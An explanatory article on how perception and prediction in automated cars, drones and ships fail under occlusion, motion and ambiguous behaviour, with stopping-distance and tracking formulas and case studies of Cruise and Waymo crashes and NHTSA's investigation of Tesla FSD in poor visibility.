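# How AI perception fails under occlusion, motion and ambiguous behaviour in driving, drone flight and navigation at sea

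## How automated vehicles, drones and ships perceive and predict

In an automated car, drone or ship, perception means using sensor measurements to work out what objects are around the vehicle, where they are and how they are moving. Prediction means estimating how those objects will move over the next few seconds. The vehicle relies on both to steer and brake, so a mistake in either can cause a collision even when every other part works as designed.

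Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now runs a daily commercial robotaxi service in several American cities. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Drones and crewless ships follow the same general scheme with other sensors, but drones have far less time to react and ships have far more. In all these settings, perception fails in recurring ways when something blocks the view, things move fast, or another person's intention is unclear.

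### One cyclist, step by step

Suppose a cyclist is riding along the kerb 40 metres ahead of an automated car. Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025), in *To New Beginnings*, a survey of perception software from the Technical University of Munich, divide the car's work into sensing, perception, planning and control, and split perception again into detection, tracking and prediction. (Perception also includes localization, the car's estimate of its own position.)

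A camera records the brightness and colour of each pixel, and a lidar (a laser scanner) records a cloud of distances, but neither output marks where a cyclist ends and a hedge begins. Detection adds that boundary. A neural network finds a group of pixels or points, puts a box around it, and assigns the box a class (such as "cyclist"), a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A missed detection occurs when the network produces no box for the cyclist. A false detection is a box around something like a shadow or a reflection. The network can also put a box in the right place but give it the wrong class, such as "pedestrian" or "post", which matters because pedestrians move differently from cyclists and posts don't move. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and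 Technology, describes how such errors affect driving. False detections can cause phantom braking, and missed detections can mean the car doesn't react at all. If a pedestrian is classed as a stationary object, the car may make a manoeuvre that is suitable only for a stationary object.

Software discards boxes whose confidence score falls below a cut-off, which Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, set at 0.20. A higher cut-off generally means fewer phantom objects but more missed ones. The score is useful only if it matches how often the detector is right. Of a thousand boxes with a score of 0.9, about 900 should contain an object of the stated class. If only 600 do, the detector is overconfident, and every later step that weighs the score uses an inflated figure.

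A single box has no speed. Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into one record, the track, and derives speed and heading from the change in position. Done naively, this is fragile. At ten measurements a second, an error of 20 centimetres in one of two successive positions shifts the computed speed by 2 m/s, a very brisk walking pace. Trackers therefore smooth the data, often with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates the old track to the present moment and then corrects it towards the new measurement:

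x = p + K(z − p)

Here p is the extrapolated position, z is the measured position, and K is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases as the measurement becomes more reliable relative to the extrapolation. A small K smooths the track, but if a cyclist swerves, the track continues straight for several more measurements.

Stratil and colleagues identify association, the matching of new bounding boxes to existing tracks in real time, as the central difficulty of tracking. When a cyclist passes behind a parked van and is no longer detected, the tracker must either keep extrapolating the cyclist's position or drop the track. If it drops the track, it loses the cyclist's history and may start a new track with no speed or heading when the cyclist reappears. The tracker can also swap the tracks of two cyclists whose paths cross, so that each track contains the other cyclist's history.

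Motion prediction takes a road user's track, the road layout and the other traffic, and returns several possible paths for the next few seconds with a probability for each. For a cyclist, it might give 70% to riding straight on, 25% to moving out around a parked van and 5% to turning across the lane. Simple versions extend the current motion with hand-written physics equations. Learned versions, which dominate current research, are trained on recorded traffic and better account for how road users react to each other. Prediction can fail by omitting the path the cyclist actually takes, or by giving it a probability too low to affect the vehicle's plan.

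Planning then picks a path and speed for the car, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Both stages can introduce their own errors. For example, a planner can leave too little room for a cyclist whom the detector has located accurately. But neither stage can easily compensate for an object that an earlier stage missed, because in a strictly modular system the planner receives the same input whether the detector missed a cyclist or the lane was empty.

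### What the sensors measure

| Source | What it provides | Does it need a line of sight? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction; distance only by inference | Yes, and glare, darkness and fog weaken it |
| Lidar | Distance, from the travel time of laser pulses | Yes, and heavy rain interferes with the pulses |
| Radar | Distance, from radio echoes; speed towards or away from the sensor, from the shift in frequency | Yes where solid obstacles are concerned, though the waves pass through rain, fog and dust |
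| AIS (Automatic Identification System) | Identity, position, course and speed, as another ship broadcasts them | No optical one; it needs a radio path and a ship that transmits |
| Aircraft transponder | Identity and altitude; newer types also broadcast position and velocity from satellite navigation | No optical one, but terrain and the horizon block the signal |

Lidar is best at measuring geometry, and Waymo claims millimetre precision for it. Cameras capture what things in a scene mean, such as the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar can measure an object's speed without a second detection, but only the part of that speed along the line to the sensor. It therefore measures almost no speed for a pedestrian crossing at a right angle to that line.

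A van blocks light, laser pulses and, for most practical purposes, car radar, so a person behind it is hidden from cameras, lidar and radar at once. Mounting several kinds of sensor on the same roof helps when one kind performs poorly, which is the usual reason for redundancy, but it does little when an object blocks them all.

AIS and transponders avoid that limit because the other craft transmits information about itself, but this makes them dependent on that craft. A kayak without AIS or a glider without a transponder sends no signal, and if a ship broadcasts a wrong position, every receiver nearby plots that wrong position.

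### Separate modules or one network

The software that has processed the cyclist so far is modular, meaning that engineers build and test each step separately. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that modular systems are simpler to debug and that developers can improve or replace one part at a time. Their weak points are the connections between steps. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers may tune a detector to measures only weakly related to planning, and that the planner may work from delayed or simplified data after earlier steps have discarded part of the sensor record. For example, a detector that outputs only a box with a class and a speed leaves out a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

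End-to-end systems train one network to go from sensor input to driving action, instead of linking separate modules. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and Tesla's uses only cameras. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

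Waymo objects that how an end-to-end network reaches a decision is hard to understand, and one of its vice presidents told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has an interest in this argument because, as Axios notes, the standards it recommends would favour a company with a long head start. Waymo's post includes no test figures for the comparison.

The two camps also differ less than their marketing suggests. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a model with three large parts. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features. The second, a vision-language model (a network that takes images with text and answers in text), adds hints about rare scenes. The third, a decoder, uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. A separate layer checks each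 path before the car follows it. Yet Waymo trains the whole model end to end, meaning that error signals run back from the decoder through the other parts. Understanding AI finds a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram and suspects that both camps overstate the difference. Nvidia runs a classical system and a reasoning model side by side, with an arbitration layer that chooses between their paths in real time, according to Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026* (2026), a sponsored event report.

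The most important design difference for studying failures is whether the system keeps a list of objects. If it does, an investigator can check whether the cyclist was on it. A network that outputs only steering and braking commands leaves no such list, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether it missed the cyclist or chose a bad manoeuvre. Many influential recent end-to-end designs do retain some intermediate structure, as Guan and colleagues observe, though not always in a form that a person can read.

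### Who is driving, and where

The consequences of an error depend partly on whether a human is supposed to be watching. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary from the engineering society SAE International, sorts road vehicles' automation features into Levels 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinarily called driver assistance. At these levels, the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A driver who stops watching is still the driver under SAE's definitions.

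Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, whereas a Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4. The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that private owners use is driver assistance, despite its name.

Every such system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic in which its designers intend it to operate. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, in any weather except snow. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation requires these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

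### When an error becomes a hazard

Perception software makes errors constantly, but most of them don't matter. A component error occurs when the output of one part of the system differs from the truth, such as when a detector loses a parked car for a tenth of a second or labels a distant van as a lorry. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. In the simplest case, whether a component error creates a hazard depends on the vehicle's stopping distance.

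That distance has two parts. Between the moment an obstacle appears and the moment the brakes act, a time t (the latency) passes, and the car covers v·t metres at its unchanged speed v. Then it brakes with a constant deceleration a. The speed falls evenly to zero over v/a seconds, so the average speed in that phase is v/2 and the braking distance is v/2 times v/a. Together:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a latency of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car travels 6.9 metres before it brakes and 13.8 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all. Doubling the latency adds another 7 metres. Doubling the speed to 100 km/h raises the total to 69 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The road surface affects the deceleration, a. Vassilev and colleagues use an equivalent formula with a friction coefficient. For a car travelling at 30 miles per hour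 with a one-second reaction time, they calculate a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet.

The same detection error can be harmless or lead to a collision, depending on how far away the car is when it occurs. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a person standing still in its lane, and the detector misses the person for half a second. If the gap begins at 60 metres, it ends at 53, and the car has more than enough room to stop. If it begins at 25 metres, the detector first registers the person at 18, and the car is still travelling at about 22 km/h when it reaches them.

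Vassilev and colleagues base their safety criterion on this idea. They ran several detectors on images of a stop sign and averaged the scores. They class conditions as unsafe if the average falls below a set threshold at any point within the stopping distance of the sign. They stress that the threshold suits only this scenario. The criterion also works only for stationary obstacles. For an oncoming car or a child running towards the road, detection at the stopping distance may be too late. False detections can also be dangerous, for example when a vehicle brakes hard for a phantom object on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

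The same reasoning applies to drones and ships, but the numbers differ, and sometimes the best response does too. A drone may do better to swerve than to stop. A large ship slows so gradually that it may need kilometres to stop, and its crew or software will normally turn long before the stopping distance matters.

### Occlusion, motion and ambiguity

Occlusion occurs when something blocks a sensor's line of sight to an object. If a van completely hides a cyclist, the sensor data contain nothing about the cyclist, and improving the detector would not help. At best, the software can infer from context that someone might be there.

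Motion can degrade sensor data or make it out of date, even when nothing blocks the view. A moving camera, for example, can smear an edge across many pixels. Even an accurate measurement becomes outdated if the object moves before the vehicle responds. At 50 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second corresponds to 1.4 metres of travel.

Behaviour is ambiguous when the evidence is good and current but fits more than one explanation. A pedestrian standing at the kerb and facing the road may be about to cross, or she may be waiting for a friend. A sharper camera or a faster processor would record the same posture, and only her next movement or some other cue will show which explanation is right. A better viewpoint removes occlusion, and a shorter exposure or faster processing fixes many motion problems, but these remedies do little to resolve ambiguity.

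Perception errors also have causes other than occlusion, motion and ambiguous behaviour. In the experiments of Vassilev and colleagues, poor light from fog or a low sun degraded the detectors' performance most, and a low sun can do this even when nothing is hidden, moving quickly or behaving ambiguously. In traffic, the three conditions also tend to occur one after another. When a cyclist comes out from behind a van, the occlusion ends, but the tracker has only a moment to estimate the cyclist's speed, and the cyclist may then brake or ride on.

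## Objects that are partly hidden or seen through a blocked sensor

An object is partially occluded when only some of it is visible, and researchers usually measure this by the share that remains visible. For a pedestrian, an annotator draws one box around the visible part and another around the whole body, guessing where the feet are. The visible share is the area of the first box divided by the area of the second. A person 1.7 metres tall behind a car bonnet one metre high has a visible share of roughly 40%. This measure is crude because a person is much easier to recognise when the visible 40% includes the head and shoulders than when it is only legs.

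A blocked sensor is a different problem from a hidden object, though both can lead to a missed detection. A parked van hides only what is behind it, and that area comes into view as the car moves. Mud on a lens keeps blocking the same part of the image wherever the car goes, and fog or a low sun can degrade the image of everything ahead. The camera usually still captures the visible part of a half-hidden pedestrian clearly, but a smeared lens may leave no clear pixels of the pedestrian at all.

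### Why detectors miss what they can partly see

A detector learns which features tend to occur together, such as a head above shoulders above legs. When a car hides a pedestrian's legs, some expected features are missing and the car's door and mirror add unrelated ones, so the detector's confidence score drops. If a pedestrian would score 0.85 in full view but scores 0.15 behind the car, a detector with a cut-off of 0.20 leaves her off its list of objects.

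A system that detects a partly hidden person may still misjudge her position. Many camera systems estimate distance partly from the point where an object meets the ground. If that point is hidden and the network draws its box around only the visible part, the bottom of the box sits too high in the image and the person appears further away than she is.

Crowds cause a second problem when the network's output is processed. A detector typically produces many overlapping boxes for each person, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

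Suppose two people of the same height stand one behind the other, each with a box 0.6 metres wide. If the second box is shifted sideways by s metres, the overlap (the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover) is (0.6 − s)/(0.6 + s). A shift of 0.15 metres gives 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. With a common threshold of 0.5, the software treats the person behind as a duplicate of the person in front and deletes the second box, although the network had found both people. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the second person's box but would also leave more duplicate boxes on people standing alone. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object, so they skip the step of removing duplicates.

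Lidar also has difficulty with partly hidden objects because fewer of its beams reach them. Suppose a scanner's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 40 metres, the beams land about 14 centimetres apart horizontally and 28 centimetres apart vertically, so a whole adult returns around 22 points. If only 30% of the body is visible, six or seven points remain. At 80 metres, the same visible part returns one or two points, which is too few for any algorithm to tell a shoulder from a litter bin.

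Training data and scoring rules make these problems worse. Heavily occluded people are a minority in most datasets, and annotators partly guess where to draw the boxes around them. Common scoring rules leave the hardest cases out of the main score, so a developer who tunes a network to that score gains little by improving detection in those cases.

Older results on CityPersons, a standard set of street photographs from German and neighbouring cities, show how sharply detection worsened as more of a pedestrian was hidden. For pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, *Repulsion Loss* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reported an average miss rate of 7.6% when at most a tenth of the body was hidden, 16.8% when between 10% and 35% was hidden, and 56.9% when more than 35% was hidden. *High-Level Semantic Feature Detection* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reported 7.3%, 10.4% and 49.3% for the same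 three groups. These are averages over a range of confidence cut-offs. Both detectors are now outdated, and they judged single photographs without lidar or memory of the previous frame, so the percentages can't stand in for a robotaxi's miss rate in 2026.

### Remembering what has gone out of sight

A vehicle doesn't have to recognise a half-hidden cyclist from scratch if it detected her clearly a second earlier. Human infants learn early in life that things persist when out of sight, knowledge that psychologists call object permanence. Tracking software imitates this in a limited way. When no new detection matches an object's track, the software keeps extrapolating the track up to a fixed limit, perhaps a second or two, and then deletes it.

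The limit on how long a system keeps tracking a hidden object is a compromise. Suppose a cyclist disappears behind a van at 5 m/s and can speed up or slow down by 1.5 m/s². Her extrapolated position may be wrong by 0.75 metres in either direction after one second and by almost 7 metres after three, by which time she may have slowed almost to a standstill. A long limit therefore makes the car brake for objects that are no longer where it predicts, while a short one makes it lose track of people who are still there.

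A fixed limit is also a poor substitute for the real thing, because what should count is whether the sensors have had a chance to see the cyclist. Let p be the probability that she is behind the van and d the probability that the sensors would detect her if she were. After a look that finds nothing, the probability that she is there becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the software estimates an 80% probability that a pedestrian is still behind a van. If the sensors have a clear view of that spot and would detect the pedestrian 90% of the time, one scan that finds nobody cuts the probability to 29%. If the van still blocks the view, the scan can't detect the pedestrian, so the probability stays at 80% however many times the lidar sweeps past. The software can distinguish these cases only if it works out which patches of road its sensors can see at each moment. A person no sensor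 has detected yet has no track to carry forward.

### The bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. It hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote that the company did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions", according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023).

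Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a self-driving car that began to brake too late behind a bus with two sections. The car perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. The bus then slowed down, but the software kept assuming that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.

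So Cruise's software did have a kind of object permanence, and it correctly kept tracking the front of the bus after the front had gone out of sight. But it wrongly inferred the rear section's motion from a guess about the hidden front, and let that guess outweigh the evidence from the rear section directly ahead. The two sections share a joint, so the software should have treated the rear's slowing as strong evidence that the front was slowing too.

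An error like this grows quickly. If a bus brakes at 2 m/s² and a predictor uses a constant speed, the predicted position is 1 metre too far ahead after one second and 9 metres after three. This is consistent with Cruise's account that the flaw arose when the vehicle slowed close to the car "within a few seconds" of the front section disappearing.

By its own account, Cruise traced the faulty behaviour to a software release of 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, and replaced the software on all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. It reported no other collision from the same cause. It is unclear from the recall report whether the new version handled hidden parts better in general or only on articulated vehicles.

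### A pedestrian under the car

Cruise's second accident, also in San Francisco, was far more serious. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Much of the public detail comes from an investigation that Cruise itself commissioned. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the published file combines two documents. One is a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, largely about who at Cruise knew what and who told whom. The other is a redacted 86-page technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel was still reviewing documents when it reported and could not interview some employees and contractors. Those gaps affect the account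 of what Cruise told regulators more than the account of the car's movements, which were logged.

The car registered the Nissan hitting a person and slowed marginally a fraction of a second before its own impact, according to the summary of Exponent's findings in Carrier Management (2024). Cruise's recall report describes the car as braking "aggressively". These accounts can both be true if the brakes had only just started to take effect. According to Exponent's analysis, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was...*, the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian about 0.23 seconds after the bumper touched her, and the car first stopped about 1.78 seconds after that contact.

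By then most of her body was below the lidar's view, but the left-side wide-angle camera could still see her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked her. This was partial occlusion, caused by the car's own body. It was also among the hardest kinds of example, since few training images are likely to show a pair of legs protruding from under the car that carries the camera.

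Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determines whether the car stays put or pulls over out of traffic after an impact, depending on where and how hard it was hit. The subsystem misclassified this frontal collision as a lateral one, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but failed to recognise this because of an error in its position estimate.

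All this is well documented, whereas the claim that object permanence would have helped is a fair inference. The car had detected a person being hit directly beside its lane and then an impact, and no sensor had detected her leaving. Under the rule set out above, the probability that she was under or against the car should have stayed high until there was evidence otherwise. Exponent's finding that the software did not track her is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that tracking her for longer would have prevented the pull-over, because the faulty choice also depended on the type of collision.

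The Autopian goes further and infers that the car was never "aware" of her, which follows from the missing track. It also infers that the car stopped only because the trapped body upset its wheel-speed sensor, but this is the outlet's interpretation of the braking data.

Cruise's remedy changed the car's response rather than its perception. The company recalled 950 systems to update their collision detection subsystem, and said that with the new version the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. A car that stays still after an unclear impact doesn't need to locate the pedestrian. With that recall, NHTSA closed its investigation of how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians.

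### The cat KitKat

Waymo's cars can face the same blind spot without a prior collision. Late on 27 October 2025, one of them stopped on 16th Street in San Francisco to pick up passengers. KitKat, a cat who lived in a nearby shop, sat down in the road, partly under the car's front right corner. According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, a pedestrian crouched near the front of the car and seemed to reach for the cat, which moved further underneath. The pedestrian then stepped back onto the pavement. The car pulled away, and its right rear tyre ran over the cat, which died about an hour later.

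The car was stationary, so the dangerous decision was to start moving, and speed and stopping distance played no part. Witnesses said the cat had been in front of the car for seven seconds, which is a long time for a perception system that updates many times a second.

Waymo's report establishes the order of events and that the automated driving system was engaged, but not whether the software detected the cat at the time. A detailed account of the cat's movements does not prove that the car was tracking it, because a company can reconstruct those movements later from stored video. At least three explanations fit. The detector may have missed a small animal close to the bumper at night. It may have detected the cat, but the tracker may have deleted the track once the cat went underneath. Or the track may have survived, but the planner gave it too little weight. Many people concluded after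 the accident that the car had "forgotten" the cat, which matches the second explanation. This is plausible, but nobody outside Waymo can tell which explanation is correct without the logs.

Each explanation would call for a different remedy: better detection near the bumper for the first, a track that persists until the space under the car is known to be clear for the second, and a change to the planner for the third. A low-mounted sensor that covers the underside would help with the first two. The pedestrian's behaviour was also a usable cue, since people rarely crouch and reach under a stopped car for no reason, but the system would have to interpret behaviour as well as find objects to use it.

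### When the camera itself can't see

In these accidents the sensors worked, but a solid object blocked their view. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns failures in which the sensor itself is impaired. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough.

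To tell an empty road from one washed out by glare, the software needs separate evidence about image quality, such as falling contrast or lane markings that fade sooner than they should. A camera-only system has to find this evidence in the degraded images themselves. A second type of sensor can provide independent evidence. For example, a radar echo from a spot where the camera shows nothing is a sign that the camera has a problem.

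NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its more detailed second stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The document that opened this analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect that its vision is poor and to warn the driver appropriately, rather than the poor vision itself.

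In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert helps very little. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 97 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the alert comes when a stationary vehicle is 60 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 82 km/h. A warning of poor camera visibility half a kilometre earlier would have left the driver time to look up and slow down.

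Tesla started work on an improved degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months before. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In the document that closed the first stage, NHTSA notes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, so the count of nine could be too low. The same document records Tesla's claim, on an earnings call in April 2025, that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA did not know in March which cars had the improved system.

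NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear itself. This excludes ordinary rain that wipers can clear and darkness that headlights can light. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. It asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

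NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, but the letter doesn't reproduce its contents, and the title alone is weak evidence that Tesla's engineers knew cameras alone were not enough. The evidence for the change to the alert is stronger, since NHTSA states it as a fact and asks only for the reasons. Tesla may have had a reason, because a degradation detector that triggers too easily annoys drivers and may teach them to ignore it. NHTSA asked separately about any changes Tesla had made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and about hazards missed as a result.

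On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests, including those about the nine crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The investigation was still open then, and NHTSA had not concluded that a defect exists. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

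In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The crash has drawn attention back to the investigation. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) connects the two, but also reports that the main evidence that FSD was engaged is the statement of a driver who said he had been asleep. Nobody has established that poor visibility contributed to the crash, so for now it doesn't belong with the nine.

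## People and vehicles that have not yet come into view

In February 2024, a Waymo robotaxi struck a cyclist at a San Francisco intersection after a delivery truck had hidden the cyclist from its sensors. Waymo had reported a similar crash there four months earlier, when a city bus hid a passenger car. In Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV in the next lane hid a vehicle turning left across a Waymo's path. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova took these cases from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, which do not assign blame (*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, 2026). The collisions caused only minor injuries.

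Even a perfect detector would not have found these road users earlier, because the car's sensors record the same data whether or not a child is hidden behind a parked van. The software has to work out who could be in the hidden space, how soon they could reach the car's lane, and how fast the car can safely go in the meantime.

### Speed and sight distance

The simplest answer is to drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who appears. Let D be the distance between the car's front bumper and the point where a person would enter its path, measured at the moment the person first becomes visible. The stopping distance must not exceed D:

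v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Solving this quadratic for the speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t

With a latency t of 0.3 seconds and braking a of 7 m/s², a vehicle can stop before reaching a person who first becomes visible 6 metres ahead if it is travelling at no more than about 26 km/h. At 12 metres the limit is about 40 km/h, so doubling the sight distance raises the maximum speed by only half. With a latency of one second, the limits fall to about 16 and 28 km/h.

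Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, use the same formula and add a condition that relaxes it. The limit matters only if the person could get in front of the car before the car has passed. Let T be the time the person needs to get from the hiding place to the car's path. If the car's stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in time T, then either the person appears early enough for the car to stop, or too late to step in front of it. It follows that a car can hold a steady speed past the hiding place as long as

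v ≤ 2a(T − t)

If the hiding place is 3 metres from the car's path and the person walks at 1.6 m/s, T is almost 1.9 seconds. With the example values from Graubohm and colleagues, a one-second reaction time and braking of 6.5 m/s², the car can pass at 41 km/h. A child running at 10 km/h reaches the path in only 1.1 seconds, and the permitted speed drops below 4 km/h. Cutting the reaction time to 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s² would raise it to 39 km/h, so a fast reaction matters far more here than on an open road.

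A pedestrian hidden 1 metre from the car's path can walk into it in about 0.6 seconds. That is less than the one-second reaction time, so no steady speed satisfies the condition. The car has to keep slowing down until its sensors have a view past the parked vehicle.

How soon a person in front of a parked van comes into view depends on where the car's sensor is. If the sensor is 10 metres short of the van's front edge and 1.5 metres out from its side, it can see only 7.5 centimetres into the space in front of the van, measured half a metre beyond the edge. Moving the sensor out to 3 metres doubles that to 15 centimetres. At 1.5 metres out but only 2 metres short of the edge, it can see almost 40 centimetres in. Graubohm and colleagues therefore stress a wide gap to parked vehicles and favour wide-angle sensors at the car's front corners. A roof sensor reaches the same viewpoint later, although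 it can see over low bonnets.

### Covering every place a hidden person could be

A speed formula suits one van on a straight road. For junctions and curved paths, many planners use reachable sets, which contain every position that a road user could occupy at a given time. The method has four steps:

1. The software works out which parts of the road and pavement its sensors can see.
2. It assumes that a road user could be anywhere in the rest, moving in any direction at up to a maximum speed.
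3. It expands this hidden region over time. With a maximum of 2 m/s, the region where a pedestrian could be reaches 2 metres beyond its original edge after one second and 6 metres after three. For a hidden car at 50 km/h, the three-second figure is 42 metres.
4. It accepts a path only if the car never overlaps the expanded region at the corresponding time.

*OA-MPC* (2022) describes this procedure for a robot with a lidar. The sets grow from the edge of the occluded region, since a pedestrian hidden there would emerge soonest.

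A set of possible hidden states is larger than necessary if it is computed from a single moment, because earlier sensor data can rule some states out. Suppose a parked lorry hides 10 metres of a side road. A car driving at a steady 50 km/h would cross that stretch in 0.7 seconds. If the sensors have covered both ends for two seconds and nothing has gone in or out, no vehicle hidden there can have been driving steadily at that speed. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test, which keeps a hypothetical hidden vehicle only if it could have reached its present state along a path that is physically possible, fits the map and stayed out of view in the earlier frames.

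The guarantee depends on hidden road users staying within the limits chosen in the second step, and this assumption is usually the first to fail. Nyberg and colleagues, for example, use traffic rules to restrict their reachable sets, so a cyclist riding the wrong way down a one-way street may be outside the set. A developer can widen the limits to include that cyclist, but then the car must avoid a larger region everywhere.

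Even with a correct set, such planners may not prevent a collision. Many count a state as safe if the car can stop before any collision. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) calls this a weak guarantee, because another vehicle may still hit the stopped car.

### When the worst case stops the car

*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes worst-case sets as safe but too conservative to plan with, which is a common criticism. Graubohm and colleagues measured how conservative they are by simulating a car 2.1 metres wide that drives down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and passes 32.5 centimetres from three parked recreational vehicles. They compared a car that ignores the occlusions with one that assumes someone walking at 1.6 m/s could step out, and with one that makes extremely pessimistic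 assumptions (a very slow reaction, black ice and sprinting pedestrians).

| What the car assumes | Lowest calculated speed limit | Average speed beside the parked vehicles | Time for the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores the occlusions) | none | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| A walking pedestrian could step out | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extremely pessimistic conditions | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

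At 0.0064 m/s, a car takes more than two and a half minutes to move one metre, so nobody would deploy such a system. The middle row is the more important result because the car still slows below walking pace at each parked vehicle, even under assumptions that are far from the worst case. The braking is also, in their words, "extremely uncomfortable".

The car in the middle row doesn't avoid every collision either. A child can run faster than 1.6 m/s, winter roads can cut braking below 1 m/s², and someone can step out of a parked vehicle instead of from behind it. On a street like this one, with tall vehicles and almost no room to move over, any car that keeps up with traffic runs some risk of hitting a person who steps out. The scene is deliberately hard, so it doesn't show that robotaxis must drive very slowly on ordinary streets. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't decide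 alone how large that risk should be, and that cities could reduce it by keeping people from stepping out of hidden places right beside the road.

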